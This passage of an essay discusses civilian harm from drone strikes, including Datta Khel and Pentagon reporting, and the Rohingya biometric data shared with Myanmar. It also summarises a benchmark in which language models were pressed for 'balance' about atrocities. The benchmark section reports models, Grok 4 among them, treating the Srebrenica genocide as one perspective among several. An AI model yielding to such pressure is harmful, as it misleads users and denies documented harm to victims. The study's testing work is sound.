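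Armies already publish some of this information. The Pentagon's instruction is public and tells commands to report on civilian harm at least every quarter. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) shows that the Pentagon can release a total without revealing how it plans operations. But the total may well be too low, because it left out the American strikes on boats, and Airwars had tracked reports of at least 224 civilians killed by American attacks in Yemen alone in spring 2025. Commanders may also withhold reports to protect secrets, investigations or privacy, or to avoid spreading disinformation, and outsiders can rarely check their reasons.

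Public rules would also have helped the elders at Datta Khel. People who were there told the law schools they had felt "secure and insulated", because they thought drones targeted only terrorists and people working against the government. The law schools asked the United States to publish its criteria for "signature strikes", attacks on people who behave like militants but whose names the crew may not know. With those criteria, the elders could have judged whether it was safe to meet outdoors.

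Militants could use the same criteria to avoid attack. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the protected categories and the process for overriding them, while keeping sensors and exact thresholds secret. An inspector with security clearance could then check whether crews followed the rules. The Pentagon's inspector general has shown that this kind of review is possible by publishing a redacted evaluation. But Pentagon officials did not fully accept its recommendations, and the inspector could not force them to. For a rule to bind an army, a court or legislature would need the power to suspend a system that broke it.

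Redress can also fail when nobody asks the families what they want. Pakistan's government offered 300,000 rupees, about $3,200, for each man killed at Datta Khel, but most families did not take it. One interviewee explained that "our elders were worth much more than that".

### How language models behave in conflict settings

A model that never chooses a target can still do harm by describing a war badly. Kryshtal (2026), in *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?*, tested for this with 90 three-turn conversations per model. Claude Opus 4 wrote 15 base scenarios set in places such as Ukraine, Myanmar and South Sudan. Each scenario had five variations, such as the user claiming professional authority, using an ethnic slur or pressing the model for "balance" about a documented atrocity.

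Claude Sonnet 4 scored each conversation from 1 to 10. A low score meant the tested model recognised differences in power and corrected insensitive language. A score of 7 or more counted as a failure, such as treating genocide denial as a legitimate side of a debate.

| Model | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with extended thinking | 8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning | 9% |
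| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with thinking | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% |
| Grok 3 Mini, with reasoning | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 47% |

When the user pressed for balance, five of the nine configurations failed in 80 to 100 per cent of conversations. In one conversation, the user asked Grok 4 to present the Srebrenica genocide, which international courts have confirmed, as an open question. Grok removed the word "genocide" from a summary's title and presented the legal finding as one perspective among several.

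The differences between the best and worst models are large enough to matter to an aid agency choosing one. The results for each variation are less precise, because they appear to rest on only 15 conversations per model. Claude Sonnet 4 also judged its own answers. Its scores were consistent when it judged the same transcripts five times, but they could still be wrong. Two peacebuilding practitioners independently scored a sample to help calibrate the scale, but Kryshtal acknowledges that this checking was incomplete.

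The study did not ask any residents what they wanted from a chatbot. Its standards came from research on conflict and peacebuilding, and a practitioner reviewed the scenarios for realism. It tests whether models leave out local voices, among other faults, but it had no local answers to compare with the models'. All the conversations were in English.

Residents' views should settle only some of the questions in such a test. Whether a court has found that a massacre was genocide is a matter of fact, even if most residents reject the finding. But residents could say which names for their group are insulting, or how a model should speak to someone who has lost a child. The law schools asked journalists to stop reporting "militant" deaths without further explanation. A developer could ask people in Waziristan whether they want a chatbot to follow the same rule, and then test whether it does.

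### When answers reach the wrong people

The best-documented warning about collecting data from displaced people comes from a registration exercise, not a survey of values. From 2018, the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) and Bangladesh jointly registered Rohingya refugees who had fled mass killings in Myanmar. Refugees needed the resulting "Smart Card" to get aid. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021), Bangladesh gave Myanmar at least 830,000 names, along with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could decide who was eligible to return.

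Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees about the exercise. Twenty-one later learned they were on lists of people Myanmar had verified for return, and all 21 hid in other camps. By the time of the report, Bangladesh had not forced any refugees in its camps to return. UNHCR denied any wrongdoing and said it had put nobody at risk.

The agency's rules contained most of the protections that a wartime survey would need. The refugees and UNHCR disagree about how well the agency followed those rules.

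| UNHCR's rule | What Human Rights Watch found | UNHCR's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Explain clearly why it collects data and who will receive it | 23 of 24 thought the data was only for aid and a headcount; receipts were in English | Staff explained every purpose |
| Let people refuse without penalty | The one man who remembered being asked feared losing his card | Refusing did not affect the card |
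| Assess the risks before transferring data | No full assessment | It made several risk assessments |
| Do not share individual case information with the country of origin | Bangladesh passed data on to Myanmar | It had no part in drawing up the lists |
| Keep registration for aid separate from registration for return | One exercise covered aid and eligibility to return | The rule does not cover checks of eligibility |

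Twenty-four interviews cannot show how many refugees misunderstood what they had agreed to, but the English receipts are strong evidence of a problem, since only three of the 24 interviewees could read them. Even a perfect consent form might not have helped the man who thought he would lose his card if he refused. Refugees who later withdraw consent cannot change their thumbprints, and Rahman writes in *The UN’s refugee data shame, and what needs to be done* that it is almost impossible to get rid of biometric data once an agency has collected or shared it.

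Researchers asking about values can avoid some of these dangers by not collecting thumbprints or names and by keeping interviews separate from the distribution of aid. But other personal details can still identify a respondent, and totals can expose a whole village. If a survey had reported that most people in one small place wanted drone strikes, the Taliban, who killed people they suspected of spying, could have punished anyone there. The 2010 pollsters may have protected some respondents by not publishing results for each agency.

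Being asked again and again can be a burden. The Associated Press and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had investigated the Datta Khel strike, and witnesses had given sworn statements about it to a London court, before the law schools published their report in September 2012. Relatives described collecting pieces of the dead for burial. US officials still publicly insisted that all the dead were insurgents. Some witnesses may have wanted as many people as possible to hear them, but researchers should read existing testimony before asking for more, and should warn people that speaking may change nothing.

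### When consultation becomes an excuse

Tahir and Ahmad called opinion polling on drones "a horrifying farce" meant to claim "native" approval of the bombing. That is hard to defend as the motive for all these polls, since the publishers of the US-funded 2010 poll reported strong opposition to the strikes.

The charge is stronger as a warning that others may misuse the results, as the press did with Shah's percentages. A company selling targeting software, for example, could advertise that it had "consulted 1,000 residents" without mentioning that most had objected or that no answer could have changed the product. The Pentagon's AI assistant creates a related risk, because a commander could treat its quick assessment of the civilian environment as a substitute for hearing from civilians.

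The sponsor of a consultation could publish the questions in advance and say which results would stop or change the project. An independent body should hold the answers and publish refusals and objections along with support. If no possible answer would change the sponsor's plans, interviewers should tell people so before asking them to take the risk of answering.
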